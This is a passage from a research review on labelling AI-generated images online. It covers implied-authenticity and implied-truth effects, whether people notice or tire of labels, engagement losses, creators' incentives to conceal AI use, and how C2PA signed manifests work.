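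*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images were labelled, unlabelled content seemed more authentic. The labels also lowered belief in labelled posts, even when the claims were true. The experiments had more than twelve times as many participants as the German study, which makes them the best evidence that the implied authenticity effect exists.

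In *It Works When It Works* (2025), Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found only limited evidence that seeing labelled synthetic images makes people more likely to attribute later unlabelled ones to humans. Their labels convinced people that humans had played a smaller part in making a political image, whether or not AI had made it. In a follow-up experiment on how people judged unlabelled synthetic images after seeing labelled ones, the total effect was close to zero.

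Sanderson and colleagues attribute this near-zero effect to two opposing reactions that roughly cancelled out. Labels on other images made an unlabelled image seem more authentic, but they also made people more sceptical of images in general. Bayes' rule allows for this. If a few labels remind a reader how common synthetic images are, the reader's initial estimate of the chance that an image is synthetic might rise from 40% to about 49%. If 30% of synthetic images are labelled, a missing label would then bring the estimate back to roughly 40%. The near-zero result is firmer than the explanation, because separating a total effect into two opposing parts takes more assumptions than measuring the total.

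### False claims with genuine photographs

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025, later retitled *That's another doom I haven't thought about*), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked people whether they believed the claim in a post, rather than whether its picture was real. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts, six for each combination of image (human-made or AI-generated) and claim (true or false).

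A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image and on no human-made image. A third group saw one in three images mislabelled, with the label missing from some AI images and present on some human-made ones.

The researchers predicted three possible effects of labels. People might examine every post more carefully, which would help them judge all the claims. They might examine only the labelled posts more carefully. Or they might treat a label as a sign that a claim was false and the absence of one as a sign that it was true.

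The results fit the third prediction best. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, a modest gain. Those who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Labels did not change belief in true claims with human-made images.

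Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with sensitivity, a statistic that is zero for someone who is guessing and excludes any general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Sensitivity fell from 0.47 in the control group to 0.41 in the groups with labels, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

The study's design probably led people who relied on the label to make more mistakes than they would elsewhere. Half of the claims with AI images were true, so the label did not help people tell whether a claim was true. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI images on the fact-checking sites they searched, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. Those sites concentrate on falsehoods, so the shortage is not evidence of how often AI images accompany true claims.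 But if labelled posts online are false more often than others, people who rely on the label there will make fewer mistakes than these participants did.

The instructions may also have encouraged participants to rely on the labels. The researchers asked participants to identify posts containing false claims, then told those in the label groups that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated. Some may have concluded that the labels were there to help with the task.

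Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images. People may have thought that the platform would label anything false. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, which matters because a clearer label might correct the misunderstanding but would do little for people who had stopped looking for the older tricks.

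### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of images. Sanderson and colleagues looked for a gain among unlabelled synthetic images and found little. Pawelczyk and colleagues also had a small estimate for such images, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they found a clear gain among genuine photographs, which Sanderson and colleagues' reported test did not include. Both sets of results are compatible with a small benefit for real pictures and a smaller one, or none, for fakes.

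Such a difference would make sense if people combine the missing label with what they see. A genuine photograph usually gives them no reason for doubt, so the missing label can confirm their impression. An AI image may contain odd lettering or misshapen hands that outweigh the missing label. If so, the difference should shrink as generators improve and these flaws disappear. Results from 2025 would then understate how much unlabelled fakes benefit.

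Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result does not fit this pattern neatly. If a missing label made every genuine photograph more credible, people should also have believed true claims with human-made images more, but they didn't. People already inclined to believe those claims may have had less room to increase their belief. Belief in a picture and belief in a caption may also respond differently, but only a study that measured both could show this.

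The type of content may also matter. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they put AI labels on headlines. People may care less about who wrote a headline than about whether a photograph came from a camera.

Chance could account for some of the remaining disagreement. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.057 standard deviations moves the average item from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss an effect that small, so a single null result is weak evidence against it.

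None of these samples shows how the public as a whole would react. Pawelczyk and colleagues' participants were 31 on average, and only about 2% were 55 or older. Participants also rated their own internet skills highly. The researchers found no clear differences between groups, but they had too few older participants to rule out such differences.

### Whether a small effect matters at scale

A label directly affects only the image that carries it, but the implied authenticity effect can raise trust in every unlabelled image in the feed. When few fakes are labelled, a small rise in trust in the many unlabelled fakes can therefore outweigh a larger drop in trust in the labelled ones.

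Pawelczyk and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of the share of AI images a platform must label before labelling lowers overall belief in them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by 0.091, and exposure to labels raised that of an unlabelled image by 0.019. If a platform labels 100 of its 1,000 AI images, the labelled images lose 9.1 points in total and the other 900 gain 17.1, so people believe AI images more overall than they would without labels. If it labels 300, the loss is 27.3 points and the gain 13.3, so overall belief falls. The loss and gain balance when about 17% of AI images are labelled, or about 11% using the smaller estimate for unlabelled AI images alone.

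Pennycook and colleagues made the same argument about fact-checks. They estimated that warnings increase belief in false news overall if fewer than about a third of false headlines carry one. Their sharing figures support that estimate, but the accuracy ratings from their first experiment imply a threshold closer to a quarter.

These thresholds are correct only if the gain on unlabelled items stays the same however rare the labels are. The gain probably shrinks as labels become rarer, because people who hardly ever see a label have little reason to notice a missing one. In the German experiment, a quarter of the posts had labels, a much higher share than someone would see in a feed made up mostly of genuine pictures. The true thresholds may therefore be lower.

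Discernment also depends on how much people believe real items, as well as fakes. If a missing label adds equally to the credibility of real and fake images, the gap between unlabelled real and unlabelled fake images stays the same. Labelled fakes still lose credibility, so the average gap between real and fake images across the whole feed widens. Believing more real photographs may itself be valuable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt trustworthy news than to believe false news.

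The stronger reason for concern is that, if deceivers avoid labels, labels reduce belief mainly in harmless images and increase belief in unlabeled ones, including the most damaging fakes. An average over all AI images doesn't show this difference. A fake image of a candidate taking a bribe could do more damage than a thousand joke images, and a small rise in its credibility would matter if millions of people saw it just before an election.

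Delays in labeling create a similar problem. Pennycook and colleagues mention a leaked Facebook email from 2017, according to which the company took more than three days to attach a warning after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated unmarked in a feed where other stories had warnings.

### Suspicion of media without credentials

If Content Credentials or similar marks become common on genuine photographs, people who come to expect them may distrust genuine photographs that lack them.

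WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, has warned for years that people who lack the right equipment, or who cannot safely attach identifying information to a recording, will find it harder to persuade anyone that their footage is real. Someone filming police violence on an old phone may have stronger reasons to leave out a record of the file's origin than someone posting a fake.

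Whether this suspicion is justified depends on how many real images have a credential. Suppose synthetic images never carry a credential saying that a camera took them. If 2% of real images have one, a missing credential multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by 1 ÷ 0.98, so a reader who first thought the image was 40% likely to be synthetic should move only to 40.5%. If 80% of real images have one, the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.20, and the reader should move to 77%. In that case, 120 of the 600 real images in the earlier example would lack a credential, alongside the 400 synthetic ones, so suspecting unmarked images would be reasonable in general but unfair to the photographers who took those 120.

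The closest experimental evidence comes from Pennycook and colleagues' test of "TRUE" stamps. When most true headlines had the stamp, willingness to share the unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. (The paper also gives the first figure as 40.1%.) Willingness fell even though the researchers had stamped three-quarters of both the true and the false headlines, so a missing stamp carried no information about truth.

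Participants may have preferred to share headlines with a stamp because nobody could blame them for it afterwards, even if they didn't believe headlines without one any less. Pennycook and colleagues think concerns other than accuracy influenced sharing. Whatever the reason, the effect is much the same for the person whose headline or photograph goes unshared.

Other research suggests that the presence of AI content nearby can make people suspicious. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles but presented some as AI-written. This lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, which Jakesch and colleagues call the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines Amazon reviews, argues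 that the bookshop is also a mixed setting, where readers can suspect any title whose origin they cannot verify.

Neither of these works tested a missing credential. They make WITNESS's concern plausible, but to show that credentials on other people's photographs reduce belief in an honest unmarked one, researchers would need to give credentials to some genuine photographs and withhold them from others. Credentials are probably still too rare for most people to notice when one is missing. People already doubt genuine pictures without that prompt, as they did with the July 2026 photograph of Mitch McConnell and his wife.

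### Possible remedies

Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labelling as much AI content as possible. Fuller coverage reduces the number of unlabelled fakes, but it also makes each remaining fake more convincing to a reader who knows how good the coverage is. At 99% coverage, only 4 of the 400 synthetic images in the running example would have no label, and a well-informed reader would put the chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic below 1%. That reader would judge almost every unlabelled image correctly, but anyone who could keep a fake unlabelled would find it easier to deceive them.

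Labeling every AI-made image does not seem to stop people from reading a missing label as support for a caption. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' second group, every AI-made image had a label and no human-made image did. When the researchers combined both label groups, participants believed false claims with human-made images more than the control group did, and the two label groups did not differ significantly on those posts.

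Even when a platform labels every AI image, people may not believe that it does. In that same group, 67.3% of participants said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The question may have given them the idea, but their answers suggest that many people do not assume a platform catches everything.

Another option is to label genuine media too. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest certifying authentic information, citing YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice as an example. The main evidence for this approach comes from Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, in which "TRUE" stamps eliminated the implied truth effect.

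That success depended on stamping equal shares of true and false headlines. If 30% of synthetic images have an AI label and 30% of real images have a "Human-made" label, a missing label gives no evidence about an image's origin. If 80% of real images have the label and only 30% of synthetic ones do, a missing label multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5, which raises a reader's estimate that it is synthetic from 40% to 70%. A platform that tried to correct the implied authenticity effect by labeling real images could easily produce the suspicion that WITNESS fears.

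Readers would also learn much less from a "Human-made" label than from Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" stamp, which meant that fact-checkers had confirmed the story. A "Human-made" label could be accurate and still make a false caption more convincing, so nobody should assume it would work as well as the "TRUE" stamp without testing it on posts with false captions.

The simplest remedy is to tell people that labelling is incomplete. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that AI labels indicate origin, not misinformation, but leave open whether such education would prevent the side effects. Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment offers some evidence that it may not. The researchers first told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and told the warnings-only group that an unstamped headline might be either true or unchecked, but the implied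 truth effect still appeared.

This does not show that explanations fail, because three-quarters of the headlines were checked and participants who understood the explanation should have trusted unstamped headlines more. Pennycook and colleagues expect a smaller effect where people believe most headlines go unchecked, which is the situation an honest notice about AI labels would often describe. To test the remedy properly, researchers would need to give some people an accurate low figure and others no figure, then compare their belief in unlabelled real and fake images.

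A notice such as "We may not have labelled every AI image" gives readers no idea whether the platform misses one fake in a hundred or most of them, and could make them doubt everything. A figure for coverage would be more useful. The reader in the earlier example, who assumed 90% coverage, put the chance that an unlabelled image was synthetic at 6%, and would have raised it to 32% after learning that coverage was 30%. To publish such a figure, a platform would have to measure how much synthetic material it misses, ideally with a separate estimate for deceptive images, and update the figure whenever a popular generator started or stopped marking its output.

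## Whether people notice labels, tire of them and act on them

A coverage figure would help only people who look at labels. In a feed, a label is a few small words beside a picture that someone may look at for only a second or two.

When labels seem to have little effect, it is tempting to blame "label fatigue", but the phrase can refer to four different problems:

- People overlook the label from the start.
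- People notice the label at first but respond less as they keep seeing it, which psychologists call habituation.
- The same label appears on trivial edits and complete fabrications, which dilutes its meaning.
- People stop believing labels after learning that some were wrong.

Only habituation is fatigue in the ordinary sense. The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. A larger label is harder to overlook, but people may tire of it sooner. Labelling fewer items might slow habituation, but it would leave more fakes unlabelled.

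### Overlooked labels

Researchers can test whether people notice a label by tracking their eyes or asking what they remember. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, asked 2,870 British adults to read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. Some participants saw the news agency photograph that had accompanied the article, and others saw a closely matched image generated by OpenAI's DALL·E. Some people in each group also saw a line under the picture that either credited the photographer or identified the image as generated by DALL·E. Everyone was later asked whether the image was AI-generated and had to answer yes or no.

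| Picture | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Agency photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Agency photograph with credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% |

Participants did no better than chance when there was no line under the picture. Even when the AI label gave the answer, only about half of them repeated it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people read and remembered the label. The estimate assumes that all of them answered "yes" and that everyone else answered as the unlabelled group did. Without a label, about 54 in every 100 participants said "no" to the AI image, and the label changed about 6 of those 54 answers to "yes". That is 11%, so about one participant in nine read and remembered the label.

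Adena and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had seen the label, so some of the others may have read it and then forgotten or disbelieved it. They argue that inattention does not explain the result, because participants spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page, but someone can spend that long reading an article without looking at the caption. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that many viewers do not pay attention to labels, which fits the figures better.

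*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* examined attention more closely by showing 30 people 240 faces for four seconds each. Half the faces were photographs and half were AI-generated. A third were labelled "Made with AI", a third "Made by a human" and a third had no label. The label was in the bottom right corner, far enough from the centre that people had to move their eyes to read it.

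Labels did not clearly change how quickly people first looked at a picture. On AI-generated faces, they increased the number of fixations (brief pauses of the eye) by about 4%, but each fixation was shorter and total viewing time hardly changed. On photographs, labels barely affected the number of fixations. The researchers suggest that people may have looked back at the AI-generated faces to check them against the label. But they counted fixations anywhere in the picture, so some of the extra ones may have been glances at the label.

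The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain. An early response seemed stronger when a face had a label, and a slightly later one seemed stronger when the label was wrong. They interpret this to mean that people first register the label and then reconsider the face. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for each effect includes zero.

Participants also had more reason to look for labels than people using an app do, because after seeing each face they had to judge whether AI had made it. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) reports that, in a randomised experiment on a short-video platform, users rarely noticed AI-written titles in the bottom left corner of videos. A label in the same place would also have to compete with the video for users' attention.

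Platforms could measure how often people tap on a label for more information. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen interviews Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School, who cites figures from Meta that he says show only about 0.006% of users, or six in every 100,000, engaging with its AI labels. Many more may have read a label without tapping on it, so the figure doesn't measure how many people noticed the labels.

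### Suspicion and the outlet's reputation

Adena and colleagues also tested whether an AI image would put readers off the outlet. Before asking about the picture, they offered participants a weekly newsletter from The Conversation. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group asked for it, and neither the AI image nor the label made a significant difference.

Participants' beliefs about the picture mattered more. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than those who thought it was real, whichever picture they had seen. They also rated the outlet lower for accuracy, trustworthiness and quality. One participant took the caption to mean that AI had written the whole article.

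The researchers also report, in wording that is easy to misread, that AI images raised demand for the newsletter by about 10 points among people who misjudged the picture's origin. People who misjudged the AI image thought it was real, while people who misjudged the photograph thought it was AI-generated. Comparing them again measures the difference in demand between those two beliefs, and does not show that AI images themselves attract readers.

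The gap also doesn't prove that suspicion drives readers away, because Adena and colleagues randomly assigned pictures and labels but not beliefs. Someone who already distrusts the news may be both quicker to suspect AI and less interested in a newsletter. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of only those changes in belief that the random assignment had caused. They found that believing the image was AI-generated significantly lowered ratings of the outlet. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to be sure of.

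An outlet can suffer this damage without using AI. Even when the agency photograph carried the photographer's credit, 42.9% of participants thought it was AI-generated. The credit lowered that share by only about four percentage points.

### Larger, clearer and more detailed labels

A label's design affects whether people believe it as well as whether they see it. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues compared several designs in a paper for CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers. According to the summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, all the labels made participants think AI had generated or edited the content, but trust in the label depended on its design. *Unspectacular Feed* adds that adding a label did not significantly change how participants said they would engage with a post.

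The eye-tracking researchers put their label in the bottom right corner because Gamage and colleagues' guidelines describe that position as a balance between visibility and interference with the picture. The short-video platform's experience suggests that a label in the corner may not be visible enough, at least on video.

A label can also give more information. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed six AI-generated images, with labels of three lengths, to 105 people, nearly all undergraduates. The shortest label read "AI-generated". The middle one also described the picture and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events.

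Participants rated the longest label about 0.7 points clearer than the shortest on a five-point scale, and about 1.1 points more informative. But label length did not significantly affect how believable they found the images or whether they would like, share or comment on them. The subject of the images mattered more. Participants were more willing to like harmless pictures, such as mountains and animals, and more inclined to look for further information when the pictures showed protests and police.

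Chen and colleagues conclude that platforms can use detailed labels without losing engagement. The experiment supports this only for platforms that already use a short label, because every AI image in it was labeled. Participants also had time to read the labels. In a feed, people might not read an extra sentence, or the added length might make the label large enough to notice.

Some platforms are making labels more prominent. Sørensen reports that YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would put AI labels directly below the player on ordinary videos and over the picture on Shorts, its short vertical videos. Wessel argues that many other platforms deliberately keep labels discreet, which lets them meet transparency rules even though users are unlikely to notice the labels. Measuring how YouTube's change affects viewers would help test whether position matters.

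### Habituation

To demonstrate habituation, researchers would have to show the same people AI labels repeatedly and find that their attention or response declined. They would also have to rule out general boredom, perhaps by changing the label's appearance after several weeks. If people began to notice it again, they had probably grown used to the old design.

No published study seems to follow people's responses to AI labels over weeks or months. Most experiments last a single session. Wang and colleagues, whose participants saw one label on one article, acknowledge that repeated labelling may work differently. The eye-tracking researchers showed each person 160 labelled faces, enough to look for a short-term decline, but their statistical models did not account for the order of the faces.

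The case for expecting people to tire of AI labels therefore relies on comparisons with other kinds of warning. For example, people who see the same browser warning every day tend to click past it. But browser warnings interrupt people and require a response, while AI labels usually do neither, so people can ignore the labels from the first day without having tired of them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that AI labels may lose their effect as people get used to them. They cite Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), a study whose title says that fake news warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time". That describes the effect of a warning fading after someone has seen it, whereas habituation makes the next warning less effective to begin with. A platform could counter fading by repeating its warnings, but the repetition could cause habituation.

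Labels may still work even if people react to them less over time. As people grow used to AI, they may stop rating honest content lower because it carries a label, but still learn from the label how the content was made. A long-run study would have to measure both how people react and what they believe about how the content was made. If the label's effect on both declined, people would probably have stopped reading it. If only the reaction weakened, they might have become better at interpreting the label.

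### Dilution

A label can become less informative even for someone who reads it every time. Suppose a platform labels 30 fabricated pictures and nothing else, so every labelled picture is a fabrication. If it also puts the same label on 90 real photographs that were lightly retouched with AI, only 30 of the 120 labelled pictures, or 25%, are fabrications. It is then reasonable for a reader to react less to the label.

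Researchers could test whether labelling trivial edits dilutes the label by varying how many such edits carry it in a simulated feed, then measuring how people respond to a labelled fabrication. No such experiment seems to have appeared. Altay and Gilardi's finding that readers assume AI did all the work suggests that people would at first mistake labelled retouched photographs for fabrications. They would give the label less weight only later, once they had learned how often it marked a minor edit.

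Some creators already worry about that first stage. In interviews for *Unspectacular Feed*, a creator who used AI to extend pictures to fit a page layout reported not disclosing this for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another described a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation. The researchers interviewed only two creators in this part of the study, so the interviews don't show how common the worry is.

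One remedy is to label edited and fully generated content differently. In Chen and colleagues' study, 24% of participants wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of an image. But if creators choose their own labels, anyone posting a fabrication would have a reason to label it as edited.

### Lost trust after false labels

False labels could also make people distrust accurate ones. Some loss of trust would be reasonable, since a label that often appears on real images is weaker evidence that an image is fake. To measure this effect, researchers would need to let some participants discover that a label was wrong, then compare their trust in later labels with that of participants who had seen only accurate ones.

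Existing experiments include false labels but do not test how people react when they discover that a label is false. In the eye-tracking study, half of the labels were wrong, because each wording appeared equally often on photographs and AI-generated faces. The researchers did not tell participants which labels were wrong or measure whether trust in the labels fell during the session. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mislabelled one in three images for one of their groups, but they too tested how people judged the posts rather than the labels.

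A false label may therefore mislead people without harming the reputation of labels in general, as long as nobody notices the mistake. The people most likely to notice it are those who took the picture or saw the event, such as the photographers whose real pictures Meta labelled as made with AI. Most other people would learn of the mistake only from a complaint or a news report. An experiment could reproduce that situation by showing some participants a report about false labels before they used a simulated feed.

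### Likes, shares and views

Even people who notice and believe a label may not change their behavior. *Unspectacular Feed* describes experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether participants said they would engage with misleading posts. Warnings that a post could mislead did more to discourage people from sharing it. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026), which covers TikTok's decision to teach its users about AI labels, cites similar findings.

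Other experiments found a substantial loss of engagement. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, showed people Instagram profiles with visual content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Their two online experiments had 325 and 371 participants. Both AI labels reduced participants' emotional response to the content and their willingness to interact with it. Sørensen gives approximate figures for the emotional response:

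| Drop compared with content labelled human-created | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional content | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Informational content | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

Wessel attributes the difference to what people want from social media. People expect a real person behind a post about a sunset or a private moment, but care less about who wrote a product description. This may also explain why Wittenberg and colleagues found little effect, since they used misleading posts about public affairs, which offer less personal connection in the first place.

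The losses would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed. Seeger and colleagues compared AI labels with a label crediting a human, but most Instagram posts have neither. If the human label made content more appealing, it accounts for part of the gap. An unlabelled group would have shown how much each label contributed.

In two experiments reported in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, with 760 participants in total, ambiguous labels made people more inclined to avoid the content than clear labels or no labels did. The researchers attribute this to the discomfort of conflicting information. A platform that writes "may contain AI" to be safe could therefore lose more engagement than one that states what AI did.

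### Evidence from live platforms

People in these experiments mostly report what they would do, whereas researchers can observe actual behaviour on a live platform. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) found that TikTok's introduction of AI disclosures reduced engagement. Their data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

Carney and colleagues also ran controlled experiments to find out why. People thought creators who disclosed using AI had made less effort, and felt less personally connected to them. Showing that the creator had put in more effort reduced the penalty. These findings agree with Wessel's explanation. The experiments also make the TikTok result more convincing, because on TikTok creators and the platform decided which posts carried a disclosure.

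In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied a large, unnamed video platform before and after it began requiring disclosure. They compared changes in categories with many AI videos to changes in categories with few, so that anything affecting the whole platform equally would cancel out. Plays and likes for AI videos generally fell after the policy began. But labelled AI videos received more engagement than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform added the label.

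Li and colleagues suggest that open disclosure reduces distrust. If so, the policy would harm AI videos as a group, but harm the unlabelled ones more. The labelled videos may instead have been better to begin with, perhaps because careful creators both make better videos and follow the rules. Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan further work on this problem.

Engagement can also change for reasons unrelated to viewers reading the label. In the experiment with AI-written video titles, the titles helped the platform match videos to viewers, which increased the number of videos people watched by 1.6% even though few people noticed the titles. If a platform's recommendation system uses AI labels, it could show labelled posts to more or fewer people, and those posts' engagement would change even if nobody saw a label. To measure viewers' reactions, researchers need to know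 how often the platform showed each post as well as how many likes it received.

Deng and Qian (2026) registered a randomised trial, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, that could settle some of these questions. It was to run in March and April 2026 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They planned to post answers on 40 topics from identical accounts and assign 1,000 users to five groups. One group would see human answers and another unlabelled AI answers. The other three would see AI answers labelled as AI-generated, as AI-generated and manually revised, or as AI-generated with references.

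The most useful comparison is between unlabelled AI answers and those labelled only as AI-generated, because it would separate the effect of the label from the quality of the answer. But the trial may be too small to detect that effect. Deng and Qian aim to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 200 people in each group. By the usual formula, groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 or more, unless each person rates several answers. Wittenberg and colleagues' AI labels changed belief by less than that. No results from the Zhihu trial seem to have appeared yet.

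China's labelling rule took effect on a fixed date in September 2025, so researchers could also compare engagement before and after it. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reports that Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, said it would detect and label suspected AI content that creators had not declared, and that Xiaohongshu, a large lifestyle app, reserved the right to do the same. No before-and-after comparison seems to have been published, and Li and colleagues do not identify their platform or policy, so their study cannot serve as one.

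### What each kind of study can show

Researchers use surveys, simulated feeds and live platforms to study different questions about labels. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare methods for social media research, using warning labels as their example. They find that more realistic methods usually give researchers less control. They do not rank the methods overall, but researchers can rank them for a particular question.

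| Kind of study | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey with sample posts | Comparing how people interpret different wordings | People read more carefully than usual and only report what they would do |
| Simulated feed | Testing whether people notice labels while scrolling | People know they are in a study, and it rarely lasts long |
| Live platform | Measuring what people do, and whether it changes over months | Without random assignment, other differences may explain the result |

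A randomised experiment on a live platform gives the strongest evidence of whether labels change behaviour, followed by a simulated feed and then a survey. Live data without random assignment are harder to rank. They record real behaviour, but a well-designed simulated feed gives better evidence that the label caused it. Surveys are the best way to study what people believe, because likes and views do not show how somebody interpreted a label.

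Platforms are best placed to use the strongest study design. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users but seldom disclose them. No platform seems to have published a randomised test of AI labels, or figures showing whether users respond less to the labels over time. Outsiders also lack regular figures on how many people see a label, how many open it, and how often creators successfully dispute one.

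A platform could run such a test without hiding legally required labels by labeling every AI post and randomly varying the label's size or position. Independent researchers have fewer options. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that adds labels to their feeds, although people who agree may be unusually interested in the subject. On open networks such as Bluesky, researchers can build parts of the service themselves. Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose this as a way to run realistic experiments without a company's permission.

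### Why creators leave labels off

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, points out that if labels reduce engagement, creators who depend on views have a reason not to add them. Creators may also worry about their reputation. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

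Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A creator who has used AI can disclose it or conceal it and risk detection. Leaving out production costs and the platform's commission, which are the same either way, the two choices are worth:

**disclose: f × v**

**conceal: β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v**

Here v is the quality of the AI content, with human-made content worth 1, and f is the fraction of v left after viewers see an AI label. The platform detects concealed AI content with probability β. When it does, the platform imposes a penalty p, and viewers reduce the content's value again by the factor k because the creator hid the use of AI.

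For example, suppose AI content is as good as human work (v = 1) and a label leaves it with 70% of its value. Wu and colleagues illustrate their results with a 60% chance of detection and a k of 0.8. Disclosure is then worth 0.70. Concealment is worth 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.74, so the creator conceals. A penalty of 0.1 for detected concealment lowers its value to about 0.68, so the creator discloses. Without a penalty, a creator would disclose only if the label left at least 77% of the content's value.

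When AI content is moderately good, creators in the model divide into three groups. Those whose audiences dislike AI most make the content themselves, those whose audiences dislike it somewhat use AI and conceal it, and those whose audiences hardly mind use AI and disclose it. Labels therefore appear on the content whose viewers care least about its origin, while some AI content whose viewers care more goes unlabelled.

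The platform may have little incentive to correct this. In the model, it earns a share of the revenue from engagement. Once AI content is good enough, the platform profits most by setting no penalty, and more accurate detection lowers its profit because more content receives a label that viewers dislike. The model leaves out legal fines, advertisers' objections and users who quit because they feel deceived, all of which could push a platform towards stricter enforcement. Wu and colleagues also find that compulsory disclosure always reduces creators' total profit, even when it benefits the platform.

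Wu and colleagues' results depend on how much viewers dislike labels. They assume that a label never makes content more valuable and that it removes half the value on average across all creators. Seeger and colleagues found a loss of about that size for emotional content, but other experiments found little or no loss. If Li and colleagues are right that labels reduce distrust, some creators would gain by disclosing and would need no penalty to make them do so.

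Platforms could also reduce what creators lose by disclosing AI use. Carney and colleagues' results suggest that it would help to let creators describe the work they did themselves. *Unspectacular Feed* proposes showing each creator's record of past disclosures, so that creators can build a reputation for honesty, but its small trial did not test whether this would persuade reluctant creators to disclose. In Seeger and colleagues' research, people responded better to AI-enhanced content when they learned about the AI only after viewing it. A platform that delayed its labels for this reason would put engagement ahead of viewers' interests, because people might share a post before seeing its label.

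These measures would do little to persuade someone who wants to deceive to disclose AI use. A creator whose audience dislikes AI can usually make honest content instead, but someone faking a news event has no real event to photograph. A label may remove nearly all of a fake news picture's value. In the model, with a 60% chance of detection, concealment would still be worthwhile unless the penalty exceeded about two-thirds of that value. If the deceiver could reduce the chance of detection to 10%, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the value. A platform that wants to label such pictures needs evidence of origin from the file itself, because it cannot rely on the people who post them.

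## Signed metadata and how showing it changes trust

Signed metadata in a picture's file can provide evidence of where the picture came from. Experiments suggest that how a website or app displays this evidence affects how much readers trust the picture and its publisher.

### How a C2PA manifest works

A manifest is a single signed record in the C2PA standard, and "Content Credential" is the public name for the same thing. Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera makes the manifest in five steps:

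1. It writes statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. These can cover when and where the photographer took it, the camera's settings and whether AI had any part in it.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a number that depends on every bit of the image data.
3. It lists that hash alongside hashes of the assertions in a summary, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold.
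5. It adds a certificate, which names the signer and contains a matching public key, and if possible a time-stamp from a trusted service.

The hash ties the record to one picture. SHA-256, which C2PA gives as an example of a suitable method, turns a file of any size into one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers. The same file always produces the same number, changing a single pixel produces a different one, and nobody has a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. Hashes protect the assertions in the same way, so altering the recorded date also breaks a match.

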